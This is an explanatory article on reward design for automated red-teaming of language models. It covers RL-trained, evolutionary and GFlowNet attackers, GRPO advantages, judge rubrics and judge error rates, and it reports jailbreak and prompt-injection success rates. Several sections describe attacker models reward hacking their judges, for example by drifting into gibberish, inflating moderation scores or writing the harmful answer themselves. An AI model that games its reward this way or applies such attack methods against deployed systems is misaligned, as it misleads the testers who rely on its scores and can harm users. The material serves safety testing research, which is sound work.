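# Reward design for automated red-teaming of language models

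## How automated red-teaming works and what the reward does

Red-teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it misbehave, for example by insulting a user, leaking private data or helping with a crime. The aim is to find these failures before users do. Human testers began this work and still do much of it, but they are slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming, a search procedure, often a second language model, writes the test inputs. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with fixed benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model. Developers can tune a model until a benchmark stops turning up problems, whereas a search can adapt to each model's weaknesses.

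Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the search then produces more attempts like those that scored well. The choice of reward therefore determines whether the search finds any failures, whether it keeps finding the same one, and what the resulting failure rate means.

### Measuring safety and supplying training examples

Developers use the failures in two ways, one of which is measurement. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model holds long simulated conversations with the model under test. A judge model rates each transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Anthropic's pilot study compared 14 leading models on 111 scenarios. The company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses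 it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

The other use is safety training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or an email to divert an AI agent from its user's task. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a smaller experiment, described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) paired the harmful replies that successful attacks had produced with short refusals, and trained the model to prefer the refusals. Tava used other pairs to train the model to prefer helpful answers when a request was harmless, so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

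Both uses depend on how broad the search was. A low failure rate can come from a safe model or a poor search, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that if no test case draws out harmful behavior, that is evidence of low risk only on the kinds of cases tested. OpenAI's 0.05% likewise describes resistance to one attacker's output. Training has the same limit, since a model can learn directly only from failures that somebody found.

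### One turn of the cycle

Nearly all the methods share a four-step loop. The *attacker* proposes a prompt. The *target*, the model under test, answers it. The *judge*, a classifier or another language model, scores the answer. The score then guides what the search tries next.

In Tava's experiment, the attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The target, a smaller model called Phi-4-mini, answered all 1,536 attacks. A classifier judged each answer, giving the attacker a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A training step then shifted the attacker toward the prompts that had worked, and it wrote a new batch. Each run had 24 of these updates, and the target got its own safety training after every second one. The attacker's median success rate in training still rose from about 4% in the first three updates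 to about 40% in the last three.

The usual summary measure is the *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. Tava records success on the first attempt and within eight attempts. The second figure can never be lower than the first and is often far higher, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had.

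### Five ways to search

The methods differ mostly in the fourth step, where the score comes back.

The simplest method is prompted refinement. A general-purpose language model follows instructions to probe the target, reads the reply and tries again. Its weights never change, so whatever it learns lasts only as long as the conversation. The score doesn't have to influence these attempts. In Petri, the auditor reacts to what the target writes, and the judge rates the transcript afterwards, mainly to help researchers find the conversations worth reading.

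Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts and creates new prompts from them. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) start with 50 prompts. A language model produces offspring by rewriting one prompt (mutation) or combining several (crossover). A content-moderation tool scores the target's reply to each offspring from 0 to 1. This score is the offspring's fitness, reduced by 15% if the reply is a refusal. Fitness influences which prompts become parents, and a run ends after 2,000 evaluations.

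Rainbow Teaming, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes in detail, extends the evolutionary approach by keeping an archive of varied attacks. It sorts prompts into a grid with, for example, the category of harm along one axis and the style of attack along the other. A new prompt competes only with the one already in its cell, so a strong attack cannot displace a weaker one in a different cell. The new prompt replaces the old one if the judge finds that it drew the more unsafe response.

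Reinforcement learning uses the score to update the attacker's weights, so a single training run yields a model that can write new attacks on demand. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker this way, with three levels of reward: low for output that contained no extractable attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for one that worked. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined the archive with trained attackers in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. They trained several specialized attackers and used a grid of harm categories and attack styles to organize the training data.

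The last approach trains the attacker toward a different goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, using a technique called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A prompt with half the top reward should then appear half as often as the best one, rather than vanish. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe such training as notoriously unstable, and noisy rewards make the instability worse.

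### The reinforcement-learning objective

Most of the argument about rewards concerns attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and the mathematics is short. Write $\pi$ for the attacker, which gives every possible prompt $x$ some probability. Write $p$ for the target, $y$ for its response and $R(y)$ for the reward. Leaving aside the instructions that the attacker itself receives, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, give the goal of training as

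$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score over many prompts drawn from the attacker. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is just the attack success rate per attempt. The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

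$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the attacker before this training. The divergence is zero when the two models match and grows as the attacker produces more prompts that the reference model would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized.

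The penalty has two purposes. Hong and colleagues describe it as a way of keeping prompts close to natural language, since an unrestrained search can drift into gibberish that scores well. Perez and colleagues added it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. It prevents collapse only indirectly, because it rewards resemblance to the original attacker rather than variety. Hong and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ made the attacks more varied but much less successful, because an attacker kept close to a model that is bad at red-teaming stays bad at it.

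The objective leaves open how to adjust the attacker after a batch of scores. Many recent attackers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. Older methods commonly trained an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each output with its siblings. For one instruction the attacker writes a group of $G$ attacks, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the *advantage* of attack $i$ is

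$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss and does not affect $A_i$.

Suppose 2 attacks in a group of 16 succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If 8 of the 16 had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation reinforces rare successes more strongly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias because it weights instructions differently according to their difficulty. The Dr. GRPO variant subtracts the mean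 but does not divide by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

If all 16 attacks earn the same reward, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train an attacker and a target in alternation, and sets the advantage to zero in that case. The attacker therefore learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails equally. The formula also uses only the rewards, so two successes with the same reward get the same advantage, even if one repeats a trick the attacker has used many times and the other uses a new one.

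### The first results, from 2022

Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, introduced training one language model to red-team another. They attacked a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a smaller model, which they had trained to recognize offensive replies, as the judge. At first they didn't train the attacker and only prompted a language model for questions to ask someone. Out of half a million of these questions, 3.7%, or more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

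They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, at several strengths of the KL penalty. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of its questions drew replies that the classifier labeled offensive, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. The attacker had converged on one successful line of questioning, which researchers call *mode collapse*. With the strongest penalty they tried, its questions were about as effective and varied as a set written by paid human adversaries.

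The reward in that experiment rose continuously with the classifier's estimate of how likely the reply was to be offensive, so replacing a pass-or-fail reward with a finer score was not enough to keep the attacks varied. Later work has found the same trade-off with other rewards and algorithms. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) attributes the repetition to the attacker overfitting to its reward. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues still saw variety collapse under GRPO.

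### A toy example

An invented example illustrates the trade-off, and later sections return to it. Every possible attack on the target belongs to family A, B or C. The table gives the chance that an attack from each family succeeds and how often an untrained attacker tries that family.

| Family | Chance of success | Share of attempts | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 30 |
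| B | 50% | 15% | 75 |
| C | 5% | 80% | 40 |
| All | 14.5% | 100% | 145 |

The untrained attacker spends most of its effort on the attack family that works least, and 14.5% of its individual attempts succeed. If a goal counts as reached when any of eight independent attempts succeeds, its success rate is about 71%.

Suppose training increases the expected reward, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The best possible attacker uses A every time and succeeds on 60% of attempts, about four times the starting rate. It never tries B, which works nearly as well. A KL penalty reduces the reward for shifting to A. If each family is treated as a single choice, a complete shift to A has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty lowers the reward from 0.60 to 0.30, which is still higher than the 0.145 of an attacker that never changed. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.15,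 the complete shift is worse than no training.

For this target, the reward has to guide the search toward failures, since more than 85% of the untrained attacker's attempts produce none. It also has to keep the search from finding only one kind of failure. A team that saw only A could fix A completely and still release a model that fails on half of all attacks from B.

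## Why a search often needs graded rewards

In the toy example, about one attack in seven succeeds before any training, so a pass-or-fail reward has many successes to reinforce. Well-defended models are harder to break. If only one attack in a thousand works, a pass-or-fail reward scores almost every attempt zero, so promising failures get the same score as hopeless ones. A graded reward can separate them, but whether that helps depends on how rare success is and what the grades measure.

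### Four properties of a reward

Graded, dense, shaped and accurate are four independent properties of a reward. Discussions often treat the first three as the same thing and assume that a reward with these properties is also accurate.

A *graded* reward has many possible values rather than two. A *dense* reward gives feedback on most attempts, or at most steps of a long one, whereas a *sparse* reward is nearly always zero. A reward can be both graded and sparse. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a judge that rates replies on scales from 0 to 10, but their formula multiplies the ratings, so a reply that is neither harmful nor detailed gets a reward of zero. If the target answers every attack with a one-line refusal, every attack gets zero.

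A *shaped* reward includes extra terms that guide learning but aren't the goal. The attacker in *David vs. Goliath* (2026) earns reward for succeeding, and for the strategic coherence of its messages whether or not they work. Without the coherence term, its final success rate was 58.5% instead of 67.0%.

An *accurate* reward increases with the harm that testers care about. A reward equal to the length of the target's reply would be graded and dense but inaccurate, because length has almost nothing to do with harm. A careful expert's yes-or-no verdict is accurate, even if the answer is nearly always no.

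### Selection needs differences

The case for graded rewards is that a search improves only by favoring some attempts over others, which it can do only if their rewards differ. Against a robust target, a binary reward is zero for nearly every attempt, so the search spends most of its effort without learning anything.

For evolutionary search, the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970, makes the dependence on differences exact. Let $z$ be any measurable trait of a prompt, and let $w$ be its fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

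$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is the effect of selection. As *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) explains, a positive covariance between fitness and a trait means the trait is beneficial and its average will rise. The second term covers differences between parents and their offspring, which in red-teaming come from the model that rewrites the prompts.

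Suppose all 50 prompts in a population fail, but the 10 in family B draw partial answers. A judge scores those 10 at 0.3 and the other 40 at 0.1. The covariance between score and membership in B is 0.032, and the mean score is 0.14. If each prompt leaves offspring in proportion to its score, selection raises B's share by 0.032/0.14, or about 0.23, from 20% to 43%. With a binary reward, all 50 prompts score zero and the algorithm has to pick parents at random. Every prompt then has the same expected fitness, so the expected covariance is zero and selection gives B no advantage. The prompts still change as the model rewrites them, but the reward doesn't influence the direction.

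Fitness can itself be the trait. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar w},$$

which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives it in this way. Selection improves a population only as far as its members differ in fitness.

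With a success rate of 1%, a population of 50 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no successes. At 0.1%, the chance is 95%. A binary reward also causes a problem when only one prompt succeeds, because that prompt has all the fitness in the population and strictly proportional selection makes it the parent of the entire next generation.

Some evolutionary methods avoid numerical scores. In Rainbow Teaming, a judge compares replies in pairs and can rank one above the other even if both are mostly refusals, so the search still has a basis for selection.

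Search-based software testing has a version of this difficulty, called the *flag problem*. An algorithm looks for inputs that make a program take a particular branch. If the branch requires a number to equal 1,000, the algorithm can score an input of 990 above one of 200 because 990 is closer. But if the branch depends on a true-or-false variable, called a flag, every input that leaves the flag false gets the same score, and the search becomes little better than guessing. One remedy is to rewrite the program so that the search can use the numerical condition behind the flag.

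### Groups with identical rewards

In GRPO, an attacker learns from a group of attacks only if their rewards differ. Let $p$ now stand for the chance that a single attack succeeds, and let $G$ be the size of the group. If the attempts are independent, they all earn the same binary reward with probability

$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}.$$

The table applies this formula to groups of 16. The last column assumes a batch of 96 groups, as in Tava's experiment.

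| Chance that an attack succeeds | Groups with identical rewards | Useful groups per batch of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 8% | 88 |
| 1% | 85% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 1 or 2 |

At a 0.1% success rate, the target has to answer 1,536 attacks for the attacker to learn from one or two groups. The formula is symmetric, so a 99% success rate wastes as many groups as a 1% rate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that a model gradually runs out of signal as it improves, because the easy prompts start to produce groups of only successes while the hard ones still produce groups of only failures.

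The average success rate usually understates how many groups are uninformative because their rewards are identical. Suppose attacks never work for half of the harmful requests and work 29% of the time for the other half. The average is still 14.5%, but just over 50% of groups have identical rewards, compared with 8% if all requests were equally difficult. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that, for a given average, uneven difficulty never reduces this share. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in groups of four, starting from a success rate of about 25%. The formula predicts that 32% of groups will be uninformative at that rate, but 69% were in the run they logged.

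The extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes becomes a problem if the judge makes mistakes. A lone success among 16 attacks has an advantage of about 3.9, by a formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). If real successes occur once in a thousand attacks and the judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, there will be about ten false successes for every real one, and most of the training signal will come from the judge's errors.

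Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, used a binary reward to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker to write prompt injections against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker had no successes at the start, so it had no signal to learn from. After training, it succeeded on none of 560 test cases with ten attempts at each. Attackers that had first practiced on easier targets, a remedy discussed in a later section, succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. A team that relied on training directly against these targets would therefore have reported a 0% success rate for models with serious weaknesses.

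Graded rewards can fail in a similar way. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training a fact-checking model, argues that any reward with little spread inside a group causes the same collapse. A judge with a 100-point scale doesn't help if it scores every refusal at zero. Tiny differences don't necessarily help either, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes small differences count as much as large ones. If a judge scores 16 equivalent refusals at random between 0.01 and 0.02, the attacker will train on that randomness as though it were a real ranking.

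### Repeated trials as an alternative

A language model's replies vary, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. Someone could object that binary rewards are therefore already graded, because running an attack many times gives a success rate that can take many values. This rate also has an advantage over a judge's opinion of near misses, since it is based on actual successes.

The trouble is the cost. With $n$ trials of each attack, the standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

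$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Each prompt needs about 1,200 trials for the gap between success rates of 1% and 2% to equal two standard errors. Testing 50 prompts this way would take about 60,000 queries, while Shelar and Desell's whole search ends after 2,000 evaluations. Far fewer trials are needed once success is common. Separating family A, at 60%, from family B, at 50%, takes about 200 trials of each, and separating B from family C, at 5%, takes only six of each.

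Graded scores can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to compare two attacks. If the attacks have average scores of 0.1 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, then 18 trials of each are enough to separate them by the same standard. This helps only if the attack with the higher score is also more likely to succeed.

Reinforcement learning pools weak evidence from many similar prompts, so it doesn't have to measure every attack separately. Some of the lost signal also comes from GRPO's comparison with the group average rather than from the binary reward. Nie and colleagues replaced that comparison with a fixed rule, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. In groups of four, the model's accuracy on mathematics reached 73.8% with the fixed rule, against 28.4% with the usual comparison. In groups of eight,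 it reached 85.8% and 81.7% respectively.

Those are large gains without any grading, but the model could already solve about a quarter of the problems. When success is extremely rare, pushing the model away from failed prompts gives it little guidance, because nearly every other prompt would fail too. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, the average push from such groups is proportional to the gradient of the success probability, which is normally tiny when that probability is near zero.

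### EvoFlint's two-part fitness

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to attacks that unfold over a conversation. The system evolves plans for conversations of up to ten turns. One plan might draw a partly harmful answer at the fourth turn before the target starts refusing, while another meets refusals throughout. A binary measure scores both plans at zero, so the search cannot use the partial answer to select the first plan over the second.

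EvoFlint tries each plan three times and records two scores: the share of trials that end in a policy violation, and *peak severity*, the judge's highest rating for any reply in any trial, rescaled from five points to a range of 0 to 1. A plan ranks above another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A plan with no successes and a peak of 0.5 therefore ranks above one with no successes and a peak of 0. Keeping the scores separate also lets the search retain both a plan that often draws mildly harmful replies and one that rarely succeeds but draws a much more harmful reply.

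Peak severity is a maximum, so a single rating error can distort it. Three trials of ten turns give the judge 30 replies to rate. If the judge overrates 2% of harmless replies, a plan that draws only harmless replies has a 45% chance of receiving at least one inflated rating, and one is enough to inflate its peak. Longer conversations make such an error more likely.

On a benchmark of 159 harmful behaviors, EvoFlint's success rate averaged 72.1% across four targets, compared with 44.0% for the best of six other methods. It is unknown how much of this difference comes from the fitness measure, because EvoFlint also keeps an archive of varied plans and shares lessons between generations, and Qiao and colleagues report no run with binary fitness for comparison.

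### Experiments that vary the reward

A few experiments change only the reward. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 88% when the reward is a judge's score from 0 to 10 and 82% when it is binary. Both figures are for a single target on which success was common.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) directly compare binary and partial-credit rewards outside red-teaming. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the help of tools, either rewarding only exact matches with the correct answer or giving partial credit for overlapping words. Average scores across five benchmarks were almost the same, 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with partial credit. Partial credit helped on factual questions, raising the score on the hardest set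 from 21.1 to 22.9. It hurt on arithmetic and financial tables, where an answer with one wrong digit can still overlap heavily with the correct answer.

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on red-teaming. The attacker was a small neural network that chose among five ways of rewriting a prompt, and a helper model did the rewriting. The targets were four open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers scored each reply by converting it into a numerical representation of its meaning and measuring its similarity to a reference answer from a model without safety training. The dense reward was based on the similarity itself, and the sparse reward on whether the similarity exceeded 0.7.

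In one documented search, a flat refusal had a similarity of 0.35, a later failed attempt reached 0.78, and the eventual success reached 0.93. A score that rises like this can guide a search before any attempt succeeds.

The table gives success rates over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The second column covers harmful requests the attacker had not rewritten.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
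|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The dense reward did better on both Llama models by about four percentage points, though the intervals overlap. The sparse reward did better by about 17 points on Qwen and 10 on Tiny-aya, where the intervals don't overlap. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards do worse on targets that refuse more, because successes are too infrequent to learn from. They think a dense reward can hold the attacker back on easier targets if similarity is a poor proxy for success. In line with this, the dense reward did better in every case when they added safety filters to the targets, which made success rarer.

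The explanation is plausible, but the unfiltered results support it only weakly. Before any rewriting, prompts succeeded less often against Qwen (16.3%) than against the larger Llama model (25.0%), so Qwen wasn't an easier target to begin with. However, the intervals around both figures are wide.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the main text and the appendix define the rewards differently. The main text describes the dense reward as an average similarity and the sparse reward as strictly 0 or 1. In the appendix formulas, the dense reward is the highest similarity among a batch of questions, divided by the maximum number of steps. The sparse reward is the share of questions in the batch that pass the threshold without a refusal phrase. By those formulas, the "sparse" reward is graded too, and it is nearly identical to the success rate used for evaluation. The dense reward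 can be high even when only one question goes well and all the others fail. The results for Qwen and Tiny-aya may therefore reflect the benefit of an accurate reward more than any harm from grading.

The same experiments also tested shaping. Adding a one-time bonus to the dense reward for passing a similarity threshold brought no measurable improvement on any target.

### When partial scores mislead

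In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded an attacker directly with the output of a detector from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. This output was a poor proxy, and it typically led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking than their later method, which used a language model as the judge.

The toy example shows how a graded reward can steer a search toward less successful attacks. Suppose that failed attacks from families A and B draw flat refusals, which score zero, while failed attacks from C draw vague, partly compliant replies that score $s$. The expected rewards are 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and $0.05+0.95s$ for C. If $s$ is below about 0.58, A has the highest expected reward. Above that, the attacker maximizes its expected reward by using only C, which lowers its success rate from 14.5% before training to 5%. A binary reward would have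 avoided this, and it would have worked well enough because only 8% of groups would have been uninformative.

Now suppose the developers strengthen the target until every family succeeds a hundred times less often. A binary reward is almost useless at these rates. But family A's expected reward is only 0.006, so a partial score of about 0.0055 is enough to make C look better. As success becomes rarer, the total reward depends more on how the judge ranks failures, and a small bias in that ranking can determine where the search goes.

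Grading is therefore most useful when binary rewards would give every prompt in most groups or populations the same score, the judge can distinguish among failures, and the failures it ranks highly are close to real successes. Testers can partly check the last condition on a weaker target, where successes are frequent enough to count. If prompts with higher partial scores on the weaker target don't succeed more often on repeated trials, or don't lead to successful prompts after further rewriting, there is little reason to trust those scores on a harder target.

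## How scores are built and how attackers exploit them

The reliability of a partial score depends on its source. Most graded rewards in red-teaming come from a classifier, a language model that answers a question, a rubric with several subscores, or the target's own word probabilities. None of them measures harm directly, so training can raise an attacker's score without any increase in harm. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

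### What the different scores measure

A safety classifier learns from labeled examples to estimate the probability that a text belongs to a category such as "offensive". The estimate reflects confidence more than severity. A mild but unmistakable insult might score 0.99, while dangerous instructions in an unfamiliar format might score 0.4. A search that maximizes the score would then select the insult over the instructions.

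A general-purpose language model can judge whether an attack met a goal that no classifier covers. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a yes-or-no question for each of the attacker's goals, and used the judge's probability of answering "yes" as the reward. One of their prompt-injection goals was to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, and the question asked whether the reply did so. Although the answer is binary, the probability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Like a classifier's score, it measures confidence, but about one specific event instead of a broad category.

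A rubric measures severity. The judge rates several aspects of the reply on a scale, and a formula combines the ratings into a score. This score can distinguish a vague harmful answer from a detailed one even when the judge classifies both as harmful with full confidence.

Testers who can see the target's word probabilities don't need a judge during the search. They choose a reply $y^*$ in advance and score each prompt $x$ by how likely the target is to give that reply:

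$$\log p(y^*\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply. Suppose one prompt gives the chosen reply a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in a million. Testers who only sampled replies would almost certainly see no difference, but the scores differ by 6.9. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges' errors, includes an attack of this type that makes the target more likely to start by agreeing to help. A target that starts this way can still refuse in its next sentence, so likelihood is an imperfect guide to harm as well.

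### Rewarding the prompt or the response

A judge can score the attacker's prompt instead of the target's response, which makes training take less compute because the target doesn't have to answer. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) compared the two options and an equal mixture of both. The reward came from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. After training, each attacker had 20 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests, and a different classifier judged the target's responses. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

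| Reward based on | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Qwen3-8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 56.0% | 82.0% | 24 hours |
| Response | 46.0% | 76.0% | 42 hours |
| Both | 58.5% | 77.5% | 40 hours |

Rewarding the prompt alone did better than rewarding the response alone and took a little over half the time. With 200 requests, the gap is about two standard errors on Llama and one and a half on Qwen, so the advantage is uncertain. The training data also overlapped with the test requests, which may have inflated all the rates. Sparse response rewards could explain part of the result, since prompt rewards can still vary when the target refuses nearly everything.

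This comparison is about how to train an attacker, and it doesn't justify counting harmful-looking prompts as failures of the target. A prompt-only reward is the same whether the target complies or refuses, so an attacker could get the maximum reward against a model that never misbehaves. An innocent-looking prompt that draws a harmful reply gets no reward, although ordinary users may be more likely to send one. Ziakas and colleagues therefore used the target's responses to measure success.

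Bullwinkel and colleagues supplement the response score with a prompt score that has half the weight. The judge rates how faithful the prompt is to the goal, how well it follows the assigned strategy and how coherent it is. If every response in a group scores zero, the prompt score provides the whole training signal. In longer conversations, however, attackers often began writing the harmful answer themselves instead of trying to get it from the target. The researchers therefore set the prompt score to zero when they found formatting typical of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

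### A rubric worked through

For the response, Bullwinkel and colleagues have the judge rate relevance to the attacker's goal ($a$), harmfulness ($c$) and detail ($d$), each from 0 to 10. The reward is

$$R=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

A reply rated 10, 6 and 8 scores 10 × (6 + 8) / 200, or 0.7. The table compares this formula with a plain average of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Relevance | Harm | Detail | Formula | Average |
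|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, harmful and fairly detailed | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Harmful and detailed, but irrelevant | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Relevant and detailed, but harmless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Relevant, but vague and barely harmful | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

If the reward is an average of the ratings, an attacker can make up for a low rating on one scale with high ratings on the others. It could ignore its assigned goal, learn one reliable way to elicit harmful text, and collect two-thirds of the maximum reward. Multiplication prevents this by making the value of extra harm depend on relevance. One more point of harm adds $a/200$ to the reward, which is 0.05 for a fully relevant reply and nothing for an irrelevant one. Under the average, the same point always adds 0.033.

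However, the formula multiplies only by relevance and still adds harm and detail. A thorough, relevant and completely harmless reply therefore earns 0.5, more than the 0.2 for a reply that does a little harm. Multiplying all three ratings and dividing by 1,000 would fix this, but it would also give zero to more replies, and the search would again have fewer differences in score to use.

Beutel and colleagues likewise found that multiplying scores was the most effective way to keep an attacker from neglecting one of several aims. They also limited how much a minor aim could lower the reward. Their penalty for long prompts could cut the reward by at most half, so a long prompt that worked still earned some reward.

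### Attackers that raise the score without reaching the goal

In experiments from 2024, Beutel and colleagues had attackers try to draw specific kinds of unsafe content from GPT-4 Turbo. One part of the reward, the success score, averaged a judge's answer to a question specific to the goal with the score from a general moderation tool. The attackers exploited this average by mainly raising the moderation score. Between 79% and 89% of attacks succeeded by that measure, depending on the version of the method, but only 3% to 15% achieved the specific goal.

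A reply that scores 0.95 for moderation and 0.03 on the question averages 0.49, about half the maximum, whereas multiplying the two scores would give 0.03. The moderation score was probably also easier to learn, because one kind of offensive reply can raise it for every goal, while each question requires something different. The problem did not appear in the prompt-injection experiments, where the question was the only measure of success.

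A detector can also be too crude for its goal. In early experiments by Padmakumar and colleagues, the malware detector checked only whether the reply contained code, since whether a program is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script. The target often replied with code, and the detector recorded a success even if the code was harmless.

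In the same study, the success rate on some new goals was exactly zero because the attacker's instructions no longer matched what the detector looked for. In one case, the detector looked for images containing a certain kind of link, but the instructions hadn't made clear that an image was necessary. Such a mismatch can hide failures, since someone who sees only the zero might conclude that the target is safe.

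Attackers can exploit scores that seem too low to matter. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers score gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3, and that attackers therefore settle on gibberish. If every readable prompt in a GRPO group scores 0.01, a single gibberish prompt scoring 0.25 gets the same advantage as a single successful attack would. To prevent this, Kwon and colleagues withhold the reward from prompts that contain very improbable text.

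### How often judges are wrong

Judges also make mistakes when no attacker is training against them. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 responses to attacks from the scanner garak. They scored each response with garak's own detectors, most of which look for fixed text patterns, and with a language-model judge. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them.

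To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a reference, after checking that it agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses. By this standard, garak's detectors were right 72% of the time across the 22 categories, and the language-model judge was right 89% of the time. For malware, garak's detectors were right only 21% of the time. They still did better than the judge in four categories, so replacing every detector with a language model would make some results worse.

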